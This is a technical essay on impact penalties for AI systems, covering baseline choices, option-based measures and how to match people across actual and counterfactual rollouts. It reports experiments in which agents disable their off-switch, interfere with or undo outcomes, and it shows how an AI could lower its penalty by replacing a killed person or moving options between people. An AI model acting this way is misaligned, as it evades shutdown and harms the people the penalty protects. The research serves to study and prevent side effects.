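# Matching people across actual and counterfactual rollouts in impact measures

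## What an impact penalty compares, and where people enter

An impact measure is a penalty in an AI system's objective for changing the world. Designers use one because they can easily specify a task, such as carrying a box across a room, but can't list every vase, cable or other object the robot should leave alone on the way. Instead, they choose a reference course of events, usually the one in which the AI did nothing, and make the penalty grow with the distance between it and what actually happens.

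One way to measure the distance is by options, meaning what someone could still achieve from the current state. If the designer cares about people's options, the calculation needs one number for what each person can do in the actual world and another for what the same person could have done in the reference world. It therefore needs a way to decide who "the same person" is. This is usually trivial, but not if someone dies in only one of the two worlds, divides into two people, acquires a duplicate, or becomes an upload (a mind that runs on a computer instead of in a brain). Hardly anyone has written about this problem directly, because the standard formulas contain no terms for people.

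### The penalised reward

Work on impact measures mostly takes its setting from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a *reward*, a number it receives after each action. A *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment, including details such as where the boxes and people are and whether the vase is whole. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A *value function* gives the total reward the agent can expect to collect from a given state onwards, with distant rewards usually counting for less. If the agent follows the best possible policy, the value of a state measures how well placed the agent is to pursue a given goal from there, and option-based penalties are built almost entirely from such values.

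Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the basic idea as U = u − μR. Here u is the task (cure cancer, filter spam), R is the penalty for impact, and μ sets the exchange rate between them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave it a step-by-step form. After each action the agent receives

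task reward − β · d(s; s′)

where s is the state the world is now in, s′ is the *baseline state* that serves as the reference, d is a measure of how far s deviates from s′, and β is the scale of the penalty.

TheTERM d does not distinguish intended effects from unintended ones. An agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs, and an agent that walks from A to B may break a vase standing on the shortest path. Both acts are irreversible and both incur a penalty, but they differ in reward. The omelette brings a large reward that outweighs the penalty for the eggs, while walking through the vase saves only a few steps. The agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on β, and Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, doubt that designers can set it safely by trial. The usual method is to start with a high β and lower it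 until the agent does something useful, but a single reduction may take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm.

That leaves two things to choose, the baseline and the deviation measure.

### Three baselines and two bad incentives

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began acting. A penalty for any departure from this state also penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. When people eat their lunch, for example, the agent is penalized because the food is gone, so it does better if it takes the food away before they can eat it. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

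The *inaction baseline* is what would have happened if the AI had done nothing from the start. Armstrong and Levinstein used a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. (To give that event a real probability, they imagined sending the start signal through a wire in an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.) Krakovna and colleagues use an agent that is present but takes a do-nothing action at every step. Either way, lunch now disappears in both worlds, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But if the task is to prevent something that would have happened by default, success is a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalized until it undoes its own work, which is called *offsetting*.

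*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to remove that incentive. This baseline is what would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. An agent that rescues a vase is penalized once, when it rescues the vase. From the next step on, the baseline includes the intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by smashing it.

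Krakovna and colleagues tested all three in gridworlds, small environments where the agent moves one square at a time. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry human, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent must get to a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. In Vase, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns its reward for lifting the vase off. The offsetting agent collects the reward, then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Scores are averaged over 20 random seeds, where 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. The penalty in the table is relative reachability with discounting, which penalises the agent for states that have become harder to reach.

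| Penalty | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state baseline | 0 (takes the sushi) | performs well |
| Inaction baseline | near 1 | 0 (puts the vase back) |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | near 1 | performs well |

Both scores of 0 are worse than the score with no penalty. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best score, so a 0 means that none of the eight scored higher.

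*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) made the definition of interference exact. It removes the task reward, so that the agent receives only the term meant to prevent side effects. If any policy then gets more reward than the baseline policy, the term contains an incentive to interfere, since doing nothing should be optimal for an agent without a task. In the paper's version of Sushi, an agent given a bonus for keeping future tasks achievable interfered once per episode on average. Filtering out tasks that would have been unachievable by default stopped the interference. When a neural network approximated the bonus, the filter reduced the average from 0.64 to 0.05.

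On this evidence the stepwise baseline looks like the winner, but it has a blind spot for delayed effects. Drop a vase from a tower, and for the next second or two it is intact; by the time it hits the street, its breaking has become the default. The standard repair is the *inaction rollout*. From the current state and from the baseline state alike, one simulates what follows if the agent does nothing more, and compares the two futures. Krakovna and colleagues replace the value V(s) of a state by a weighted average over the whole rollout,

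(1 − γ) · [V(s₀) + γ V(s₁) + γ² V(s₂) + …]

where s₀ is the state the rollout starts from, s₁ is the state one idle step later, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The vase in mid-air now counts against the agent at the moment it lets go.

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline can give the wrong incentive. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes a car that has to accelerate to reach its destination. Once it is moving, doing nothing means running a red light and hitting a pedestrian. The agent is penalized for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. From then on the collision is the default, so braking doesn't reduce the penalty and probably adds to it. The inaction baseline, in which the car never left, gives the right incentive. By removing the incentive to offset effects,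 the stepwise baseline also removes the incentive for the agent to prevent harm from its own earlier actions.

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the start. Krakovna would handle the vase on the belt by rewarding the agent for every step on which the vase is safe, rather than once for lifting it. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the harm its work does. Many tasks have no clear finished state to reward. And an agent that earns reward for as long as the vase is safe has a reason to resist being switched off. They regard offsetting as unsolved, and add that "do nothing" is a poor baseline for tasks like driving, where letting go of the wheel is dangerous.

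The choice of baseline is still unsettled. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline, for the original reasons. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the field's approach as picking a baseline, often inaction, and penalising departures from it, which covers either baseline. The two baselines are far from equivalent for tracking people, because they differ in their branch point, the last moment that the actual and counterfactual worlds share.

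### Measuring distance by options

Armstrong and Levinstein explain why counting what has changed fails as a measure of the distance between two worlds. Everything an AI does or refrains from doing moves particles, and the differences compound with time, but it matters little if the US president's atoms sit slightly to the left of where they would have been. They proposed comparing the two worlds on a huge number of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The gridworld papers instead compare what an agent can still do in each world, ignoring how the world is arranged.

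If an impact penalty measures how hard it is to return to the baseline state, every irreversible act receives the maximum penalty because it makes returning impossible. The agent then receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues saw this effect in a third gridworld, where the agent could push a box aside or wedge it permanently in a corner. It could not restore the original layout in either case, and under all three baselines it took the shorter path and wedged the box.

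*Relative reachability* repairs this by looking at all states instead of one. Write R(s; y) for the reachability of state y from state s. It is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from s to y under its best policy. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, a state twenty steps away about 0.82, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over the set S of all states:

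d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Pushing the box into the corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it aside, so the penalty is larger. In the experiment, the agent took the longer, harmless path. The expression max(…, 0) is a *truncated difference*, which counts losses but not gains.

Turner and colleagues generalise from reaching states to pursuing goals. Their measure is *attainable utility*. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task. Q_j(s, a) is the total the agent could collect under the j-th of them if it took action a now and acted optimally for that goal afterwards. The penalty for a is

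Σ_j |Q_j(s, a) − Q_j(s, ∅)|

where ∅ is the do-nothing action. Turner and colleagues then divide by the sum of the Q_j(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards drop out. The vertical bars make this an *absolute difference*, in which gains count as impact just as losses do.

The experiments used random auxiliary functions, 30 by default, and in one gridworld five were enough to keep the agent from wedging a crate into a corner. The paper's explanation is that goals overlap, so an act that ruins one tends to ruin many, including the one the designer left out. The experiments also changed one design choice at a time. The full version, with the stepwise baseline, rollouts and absolute differences, behaved well in all five gridworlds. With the inaction baseline, the agent went back to offsetting. With the starting state as baseline, it went back to interfering and also disabled its off-switch.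 It also disabled the switch when the penalty used truncated differences.

The last result is the main argument for counting gains. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, the agent can achieve nothing in the baseline, so avoiding shutdown counts as a gain in options. A truncated penalty ignores that gain. Krakovna and colleagues found the same with the inaction baseline, where agents disabled the switch under truncated penalties but not under absolute ones. However, an absolute penalty also discourages improvements. In the Vase gridworld, every version with absolute differences and the inaction baseline led to offsetting. Undiscounted relative reachability with truncation did not, because lifting a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty to offset.

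Both measures are cases of one general form, which Krakovna and colleagues call a value-difference measure:

d(s; s′) = Σ_x w_x · f(V_x(s′) − V_x(s))

Here x ranges over "sources of value", V_x(s) is the value of state s according to x, w_x is a weight, and f is either the truncated or the absolute difference. x ranges over states in relative reachability and over reward functions in attainable utility.

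### Whose options these are

In each of these formulas, the best policy is the AI's. R(s; y) measures how easily the AI can get to y, and Q_j measures what the AI could collect. The sum runs over places the AI might go or goals it might have, not over people. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call such measures indexical for this reason, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also argues that the futures these methods protect are the agent's own options.

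Scaling up has not changed this. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die by themselves. With just one auxiliary reward function, the agent in the one task with randomly spawning cells earned 111% of an unpenalised agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. In another task, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects. The paper remarks in passing that it neither assumes nor models another agent.

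The gridworlds include people, but only as part of the environment. One stands at the end of the sushi belt. Another paces back and forth in one of Turner and colleagues' five environments and vanishes if the agent bumps into them. The penalised agent correctly learns to walk around the human, but no term in the penalty represents what the human would lose. The agent avoids the collision because removing the human would change the rewards that the agent itself could later collect.

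Commenters on Krakovna's post discussed whether this indirect protection is good enough. Stuart Armstrong suggested that an impact measure needs some understanding of human categories, because "pedestrian alive" turning into "pedestrian dead" is bad, while "pigeon on road" turning into "pigeon in flight" is fine. Krakovna replied that the red-light example doesn't show this need, since hitting a pedestrian eliminates more options than startling a pigeon. That may hold for a pedestrian in front of the car, but Alexander Turner granted that some effects are too far from the agent to register as a loss of its options, such as a vase breaking on the other side of the planet. The same applies to a person that far away. Greater capability doesn't help either, because, as Naiff and Goel point out, a sufficiently powerful agent could do great damage and keep all its own abilities intact, since it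 has many other ways to achieve its goals.

There is a good case for including people's options directly in the penalty formula, and *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) already defines a penalty over other agents' value functions.

### Putting a person where x was

Take the general form and let x be a person, i. V_i(s) now stands for that person's options in state s: how well i could attain a range of possible goals from there, averaged over the goals and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With truncated differences, the penalty is

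d(s; s′) = Σ_i w_i · max(V_i(s′) − V_i(s), 0)

Truncation is more appropriate for a penalty on changes in people's options than for one on changes in the AI's. The case for absolute differences was that the AI's own gains may be gains in power. A designer will seldom want to penalize the AI when a person gains options, for example because the AI has cured their illness. Truncation also still addresses part of the worry about shutdown, because the ability to switch the AI off is one of the options people have. An AI that disables its off switch lowers V_i for anyone with a goal that requires the AI to be off, and a truncated penalty counts that loss if the range of goals includes such a goal.

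In this example, Ana, Ben and Chi live in a town where an AI plans the bus routes. If the AI had done nothing, their options would have scored 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 respectively. (These figures are only illustrative.) The AI reroutes a line. Ana loses the connection to work, Ben notices nothing, and Chi gains a stop near home. Each person has a weight of one third.

| Person | Options in the baseline | Options in the actual world | Truncated difference | Absolute difference |
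|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Chi | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Chi's gain does not offset Ana's loss in the truncated penalty, which is 0.3 divided by 3, or 0.1. With β = 2, the penalty subtracts 0.2 from the AI's reward, so the new route is worth taking only if it adds more than 0.2 to the task reward.

In the first row, "Ana" refers to someone in the baseline, whose options are valued at 0.8, and to someone in the actual world, whose options are valued at 0.5. Subtracting one value from the other is meaningful only because they are the same person. The older measures don't require a similar check, because the designer writes one list of states or reward functions for both worlds before the agent starts, and V_x(s) has a value at every state s. But V_i(s) has a value only at states that contain i. The difference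 V_i(s′) − V_i(s) is therefore undefined if i is missing from either state, and it has two possible values if two people have a claim to be i.

The bus passengers are easy to match across the two worlds. The worlds share a past in which each of the three had one body, and we can follow each body forward into either world. This is a simple *matching rule*, a rule for deciding which person in one world corresponds to which person or people in the other. The person the rule assigns to Ana is her *counterpart*. Following bodies works as long as each body leads to exactly one living person in each world, a condition that can fail in four ways.

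Someone may die in only one of the two worlds. If Chi dies in the actual world and lives in the baseline, the third row has 0.5 in the baseline column and a blank in the actual column. Entering 0 for the blank gives a different penalty from leaving the row out, and the formula doesn't specify which to do. The blank can also be in the baseline column. In the red-light example, the pedestrian is dead in the stepwise baseline as soon as the car is moving, but alive in the actual world if the car brakes.

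A person may split in one world but not the other. Suppose that in the actual world Ben splits into two people who continue him equally, as in the philosophical thought experiment where the two halves of a brain go to different bodies. There are then two actual figures to compare with Ben's baseline figure of 0.6, and neither can be preferred as the original Ben's.

A copy of a person may exist in only one of the two worlds. Suppose the original Ana carries on as before in the actual world, and a duplicate with all of Ana's memories lives alongside. Ana's row still has a figure for each world. The duplicate has options, and perhaps plans and friends, but no figure in the baseline column. The weights of one third each also no longer fit, because they assumed three people and the actual world now has four.

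A person may be uploaded in only one of the two worlds. Suppose that in one world Chi's body is gone and a computer runs a detailed emulation of Chi's brain. The head count is still three in each world, so software that simply pairs people off will report no problem. But someone still has to decide whether the emulation is Chi, and whether 0.5 on the scale of options measures the same thing for a mind on a server as for a person waiting at a bus stop.

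## Decide whether the penalty needs to know who is who

A designer can avoid matching people across worlds by using an *anonymous* measure, whose penalty depends only on how options are distributed in each world (how many people are at 0.8, how many at 0.2) and not on who has them.

A town of two people is enough to show what this costs. Suppose Ana's options are 0.8 in the baseline and 0.2 in the actual world, while Ben's are 0.2 in the baseline and 0.8 in the actual world. (These figures are for this example only, and each person has a weight of 1.) With matching, the truncated penalty is

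max(0.8 − 0.2, 0) + max(0.2 − 0.8, 0) = 0.6

An anonymous penalty is 0, because each world contains one person at 0.8 and one at 0.2.

Both calculations start from the same four numbers but compare and add them in a different order. The matched penalty compares each person's numbers across the two rollouts, then adds up the losses. The anonymous penalty pools the numbers within each rollout before comparing them, so Ana's loss and Ben's gain cancel. Published measures use both methods, and the notation doesn't always make clear which one a measure uses.

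### Value functions without names

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2021) makes an AI's reward depend partly on what others can do after it has finished. The AI acts alone until it reaches a final state, and then other agents act, following policies they learned earlier. The AI doesn't need to know who they are. It has a finite set of value functions, each with a probability P(V). Each V may belong to a different agent, all may be guesses about a single agent, or one V may combine the values of several.

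In the simplest version, the AI receives a bonus when it stops:

γ · α₂ · Σ_V P(V) · V(s′)

Here s′ is the state the AI leaves behind (not the baseline state, as in the formulas of Krakovna and colleagues), γ is the discount factor, and α₂ is a "caring coefficient" that sets how much others count. This bonus pays the AI for helping as well as for not harming. A second version is meant only to discourage harm:

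γ · α₂ · Σ_V P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀))

where s₀ is the starting state, which serves as the baseline. Since min(a, b) equals b − max(b − a, 0), each term is a constant, V(s₀), minus a truncated difference.

A measure can leave out names without being anonymous. Neither formula contains a name, but only the second penalizes the swap. Let one V describe Ana's prospects and another describe Ben's, each with probability ½. The average in the first formula is 0.5 both before and after the swap, so the AI loses nothing. The second formula gives 0.5 if nothing changes and ½ · 0.2 + ½ · 0.2 = 0.2 after the swap, because it compares each V's values before and after the swap and then averages the results. The AI loses 0.3, which is the matched penalty of 0.6 multiplied by the probability of ½. If the designer had instead supplied a single V for the average of the two people, the second formula would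 not penalize the swap either.

This works because the list of value functions is fixed in advance and every V is defined at every state, so no V goes missing even if the person it describes does. But this only moves the difficulty earlier, because whoever writes down V must decide what value it takes in states where that person is dead. Alamdari and colleagues say they haven't addressed how to obtain a realistic set of value functions.

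It may be more accurate to think of an unnamed V as a role, such as "whoever comes in next and needs the workshop." The role's value doesn't change if Ana dies overnight and somebody with the same goals and abilities walks in the next morning. That may be all the designer wants for a shared kitchen or a toolshed, but most people would want much more from a penalty for harming Ana.

*Be Considerate* also has a version with names. Each agent gets an index i = 1, …, n, with the AI as agent 1, and each has its own caring coefficient α_i and its own set of possible value functions. The bonus becomes

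γ · Σ_i α_i · Σ_j P(V_ij) · V_j⁽ⁱ⁾(s′)

where V_j⁽ⁱ⁾ is the j-th candidate for agent i's value function and P(V_ij) is the probability that it is the right one. With indices, the designer can weight people differently or reward the AI according to the worst-off person. This version has no min(…), so it would have to be combined with the second formula to become a penalty for individual losses. The indices are also fixed before the AI starts. A duplicate of Ana made halfway through has no index, and Ben's two successors would have to share one.

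### What the experiments tested

The main test, Craft-World, is a gridworld modeled on the video game Minecraft. Agents collect wood and a hammer and take them to a factory to make a box. The factory needs a key. There is only one, and agents may put it down in only two places. Two agents enter one after the other, and each needs a box. The first can leave the key for the second, or walk out with it and make the second agent's task impossible. It can also carry extra wood and an extra hammer to the factory for the second agent. Each step takes 1 point off the agent's score, and leaving extra wood takes off another 12.

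Alamdari and colleagues trained the first agent 700 times with the simplest bonus, raising α₂ from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01. At 0, the agent left with the key. Once α₂ was positive, it returned the key on its way out, and at higher values it carried materials for the second agent and left the key near the door where that agent would enter. The two agents' combined reward was highest at a middle value of α₂. Above that, the first agent's sacrifices reduced its own reward by at least as much as they increased the second agent's.

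In another experiment, both agents were in the world at the same time. The second followed a fixed routine, and the first received a share α₂ of the second's reward.

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 point and raises the second agent's by 90, so it is worthwhile as soon as α₂ exceeds 1/90. Letting the second agent use the key first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 points and raises the second agent's by 8, so it is worthwhile only if the first agent gives the second agent's reward more weight than its own.

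These results show that a very small weight on others can prevent a large harm, at least if the AI has the right value function. They don't test the comparison with a baseline, because both experiments used bonuses without min(…). That comparison appears only in a small illustration, where several agents want to play with a doll that the AI can put down anywhere. The AI moves the doll closer to most of the agents if its bonus is the average, and minimizes the distance for the furthest agent if its bonus is the worst case. With min(V(s′), V(s₀)), it leaves the doll where it was, because any move would make things worse for agent 6. A penalty that compares first should behave this way, letting one person's loss stop a change that most would welcome.

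Another test in the paper's appendix pools the users before computing the bonus. Five future users need a key to fetch packages, and the AI's bonus is α₂ times the share of them who can reach it. With α₂ = 1, the AI leaves the key in a room that two of the five can enter. With α₂ = 5, it picks a room that four can enter, and with α₂ = 25, it takes the key to the common area, which is open to everyone. When α₂ = 5, agent E is locked out, but the bonus would be the same if agent A were locked out instead.

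One drawback of a penalty that can single people out is that someone has to set the weights. In one example, three agents are walking to an exit, and agent 2 loses 20 points if anyone crosses its garden. The AI crosses the garden if agent 2's weight is 0 and walks around it if the weight is 1. If the weight is 10, the AI spends 50 points on a fence, and agent 3 has to take the long way round.

In all of these experiments the set of agents stays the same, with none dying or dividing. The only baseline is the starting state, and the paper leaves others for future work. The bonus arrives only when the AI stops, so an AI that has done harm may get more reward by never stopping. The paper proves that this can't happen if there is no discounting, every step is penalized, and some policy is sure to finish from any state.

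### What others have built on it

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, by the same group, lets an index in these formulas stand for a subgroup as well as an individual. It suggests giving more weight to whoever expects less, or letting the members of a subgroup vote on a common value function, but reports no new experiments. With subgroups, the measure pools values within each subgroup and compares them between subgroups. Ana and Ben's swap therefore adds no penalty if they belong to the same subgroup and its value function is their average, but a penalty with min(…) registers the swap if they belong to different ones.

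*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty for harming others on agents built from language models. The agents do each other favors, some of which are traps that damage the work of an absent team. Penalizing favors that harm this team reduced harm among the trap favors from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favors granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the reduction in harm came from helping less. A team is easy to keep track of, and the test didn't require matching people across rollouts.

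Other designs refer to people more loosely. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), the AI estimates another agent's value by working out what it would receive in that agent's position. It therefore needs to know where the other agent is, but not who it is, and the estimate depends on the assumption that the two want some of the same things. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalizes attainable utility by replacing the AI's own values with arbitrary scoring functions. A designer could use these functions to score people's options, but would again have to choose between scoring each person separately, which compares rollouts before pooling people, and scoring the whole population together, which pools people first.

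### SafeLife: comparing densities

SafeLife, the game in which Turner and colleagues later tested attainable utility, includes an anonymous measure of side effects. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built the game on Conway's Game of Life, in which a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three living neighbors and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. Small differences can grow quickly under these rules, and some levels also contain spawners, which create new cells at random. Comparing the actual grid with the inaction baseline cell by cell would therefore show large side effects even for an agent that did almost nothing.

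Wainwright and Eckersley compare averages instead. If the agent's run ends at time t, they let the world continue and collect 1,000 states. They also collect 1,000 states after time t from a run in which the agent never acted. The density of cell type α at location x is the share of those states in which x holds a cell of that type:

ρ_α(x) = (number of sampled states with type α at x) / 1,000

They then calculate the *earth-mover distance* between the two sets of densities. If each density is a heap of earth on its square, this is the least work, measured as amount times distance carried, needed to turn one arrangement into the other. The distance between two squares is tanh(n/5), where n is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between them. This is about 0.20 for one step, 0.76 for five and 0.96 for ten, and it never exceeds 1. If one arrangement contains more earth than the other,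 each surplus unit adds 1 to the total. Creating a new object therefore adds about as much as bringing one from very far away.

Wainwright and Eckersley use this measure only for testing, because they argue that training on it would fit agents to the test. They instead trained agents with a cruder penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting value. On levels where the agent had to build patterns in an otherwise static world, raising λ from 0 to 2 cut side effects from 0.35 to 0.13 of the possible maximum, but performance also fell from 0.48 to 0.27.

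In levels with spawners, where the task was to remove patterns, setting λ = 0.5 raised measured damage to the randomly growing cells from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent kept destroying new growth to make the grid look as it had at the start. Two undisturbed runs of such a region never match cell for cell, but the measured distance between them is only about 0.1. The anonymous measure separated ordinary turnover from real destruction, which no cell-by-cell comparison could have done. This is a good argument for anonymity wherever individuals would differ between the two worlds whatever the AI did.

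The same property looks worse if the squares hold people. Nobody has proposed using SafeLife's measure this way, and the following figures only apply its formula. If a resident dies, the actual world has one person fewer than the counterfactual, and the penalty is 1. If a newcomer then moves in ten squares away, the totals are equal again and the penalty is 0.96. The penalty is 0.20 if the newcomer moves in next door, and 0 if they move into the dead person's house. A death followed by an arrival always has a lower penalty than a death alone, so an AI that has killed someone can reduce its penalty by finding a replacement.

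An earth-mover calculation pairs people up, but it chooses the pairs that make the total distance smallest. In the swap, it pairs Ana in the baseline with Ben in the actual world because both are at 0.8.

### Power added up over everyone

The most developed anonymous measure of people's options comes from Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Their AI tries to increase human power, not just avoid reducing it, but we can easily turn their measure into an impact penalty if we penalize the AI for any fall below the baseline. They mention a similar rule, under which long-term human power must not drop below its starting level.

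In the 2026 version, a person's power I is

I = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ

where g runs over the goals the person might have, C_g is the probability that the person attains g, discounted for delay, and ζ is a number above 1 that favors reliable prospects over gambles. The unit is the bit. Someone who can choose among four goals and be certain of attaining the chosen one has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Power across the population is

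P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ·I_h)

where h runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the measure favors the least powerful.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. The anonymity axiom requires P to depend only on the frequency distribution of individual power in the population. Other axioms require P to rise when anyone's power rises or when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their ranks, and to stay the same when an all-powerful person is added.

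Swapping Ana and Ben leaves P unchanged, as the anonymity axiom requires. This fits poorly with the reason Heitzig and Potham set ξ = 1 in the 2025 paper, which was to protect a person's last choice. They relate this protection to the idea of minimal individual rights. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1 and P is 0. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1 to the sum, so P is negative however much the other gains. But if one person has 1 bit, the other has 0, and the AI swaps them, the sum is 1.5 before and after. Someone has lost their last choice, but P hasn't changed, because the formula protects the lowest positions in the distribution, whoever holds them, while a right belongs to a particular person.

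Even without a swap, when two people each have many options, a small gain for one can offset a loss for the other. According to the 2025 paper's calculation, giving one person two more options can make up for taking one from the other.

Pooling first also removes the need to follow anyone through time when adding up power across moments. The AI's long-term objective combines the values of P at successive moments, and each value already covers the whole population. An appendix to the 2026 paper describes the opposite order, which first calculates each person's power over a lifetime and then combines people. That order requires identifying which person tomorrow continues Ana today. Heitzig and Potham give mostly pragmatic reasons for pooling first, and none of them concerns identity.

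They have not yet tested how the formula aggregates across people. The 2025 experiment has one robot and only one human, so it cannot test what happens when two people are swapped. The human is stuck behind a locked door, and in all five training runs the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go.

### Who is in the sum

Computing an anonymous measure still requires the number of people. For example, if three people have 2 bits each and ξ = 1, each person contributes 2⁻² = 0.25 to the sum.

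| Population | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|
| Three people at 2 bits | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| One dies and stays in the sum at 0 bits | 1.5 | −0.58 |
| One dies and drops out of the sum | 0.5 | 1 |
| Nobody dies and a fourth person arrives with 2 bits | 1 | 0 |

If the dead person stays in the sum at 0 bits, the death lowers P by 1 bit. If they are dropped from the sum, P rises from 0.42 to 1, so the death counts as an improvement.

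Neither paper gives a rule for deaths. Both sum power across a fixed set of people, which suggests that the dead stay in the sum. The nearest case is in the 2025 paper, where a pill puts a person into a permanent coma. The person remains in the sum with a single attainable goal, staying alive, which amounts to 0 bits. In the paper's worked case, this is enough to make the robot withhold the pill unless the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million per time step. The 2026 paper shows that nobody's power can fall below 0 bits as long as each state of the world satisfies at least one of the person's possible goals. So 0 is a natural floor, although there are other ways to value a dead person's options.

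The version in which the dead drop out is only an illustration, and Heitzig and Potham don't propose it. But a programmer could easily introduce it by accident, by rebuilding the list of people at every step from whoever is then alive. The results are systematically bad because weak people contribute most to the sum, so P rises most when the weakest die. If everyone dies, the sum is 0 and P is infinite.

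Arrivals cause the opposite problem. Every new person adds a positive amount to the sum, so any birth lowers P unless the child is all-powerful. This gives the AI a reason to discourage births if the list is open to newcomers. Closing the list avoids this, but then the AI has no reason to care about anyone born later.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the difficulty, expecting "issues with population ethics and the identification of who counts as human" in very large contexts. In 2025 they wrote that these "might arise", and by 2026 they thought them likely. The introductory article *Population Ethics* explains that the field deals with actions that affect who is born, how many people there are, and how good their lives are. An impact penalty raises these questions whenever the two worlds contain different numbers of people, whether or not it matches people across them.

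### When to match

The case for anonymity is strongest where identity is unclear. An anonymous measure doesn't require deciding which of Ben's two successors is Ben after he splits, or whether Chi's emulation is Chi. It does require deciding whether each of them counts as a person, and whether Ben's successors are one entry or two.

Welfare economists commonly adopt anonymity when ranking societies, and it is a respectable view of fairness there: if two worlds contain the same lives at the same levels, it doesn't matter who has which life. An impact penalty has a narrower job, which is to stop an AI from harming people on the way to some other goal. *Be Considerate* quotes a remark by the AI researcher Dario Amodei and colleagues that there's no need to avoid a side effect if everyone likes it. That condition applies to each person separately. Ana does not like the swap, but a measure that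 pools first cannot register her objection. Under such a measure, an AI that works for Ben could keep moving options from Ana to Ben without incurring any penalty.

For this reason, a penalty on lost options should match people by default. In an ordinary deployment, such as planning bus routes, tracking people's bodies is enough to match almost everyone, so matching takes little work, and it detects both transfers and replacements.

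An anonymous measure is still worth calculating as well. Suppose both worlds contain the same number of people, and the measure rises whenever anyone's options increase. If it is lower in the actual world than in the baseline, then at least one person is worse off under every one-to-one pairing, because the measure could not have fallen if some pairing left nobody worse off. The reverse doesn't hold, as the swap shows, so an anonymous score of 0 is no evidence that nobody was harmed.

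A designer could also combine the two, matching everyone whose counterpart is clear and pooling the rest. That creates a loophole if the AI can influence who gets pooled. By copying Ana or scrambling the records that identify her, it could move her into the pool, where somebody else's gain would cancel her loss. To prevent this, the designer could decide at the branch point, before the AI's action can affect the choice, whom to match, and keep those people out of the pool whatever happens to them afterwards.

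## Run the two worlds so that the same person can be found in both

To match people, a designer needs two worlds that differ as little as possible apart from the AI's effects. But worlds diverge over time, and a simulation that involves chance comes out differently each time it runs. Designers can limit the divergence through their choice of branch point, and the effect of chance by *coupling* the two rollouts, which means giving the same event the same random number in both. Without coupling, the AI may incur a penalty for killing someone who merely had worse luck in one simulation than in the other.

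### How long ago the two lives parted

If the baseline is the starting state, Ana's counterpart is Ana herself when the AI started. This requires no simulation, because the past is on record. After ten years, though, the penalty compares Ana at forty with Ana at thirty, so it includes the effects of ageing on her options. Anyone who has died of natural causes in the meantime appears as a loss, and children born since the AI started have no counterpart.

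With the inaction baseline, we compare two versions of Ana, both forty, whose lives diverged at the branch point ten years ago. They may have different jobs and different children. We can still match them because both trace back to one person at the branch point, and the same is true of everyone who was alive then. But people born later have no shared past to trace, and more of them are born in both worlds each year.

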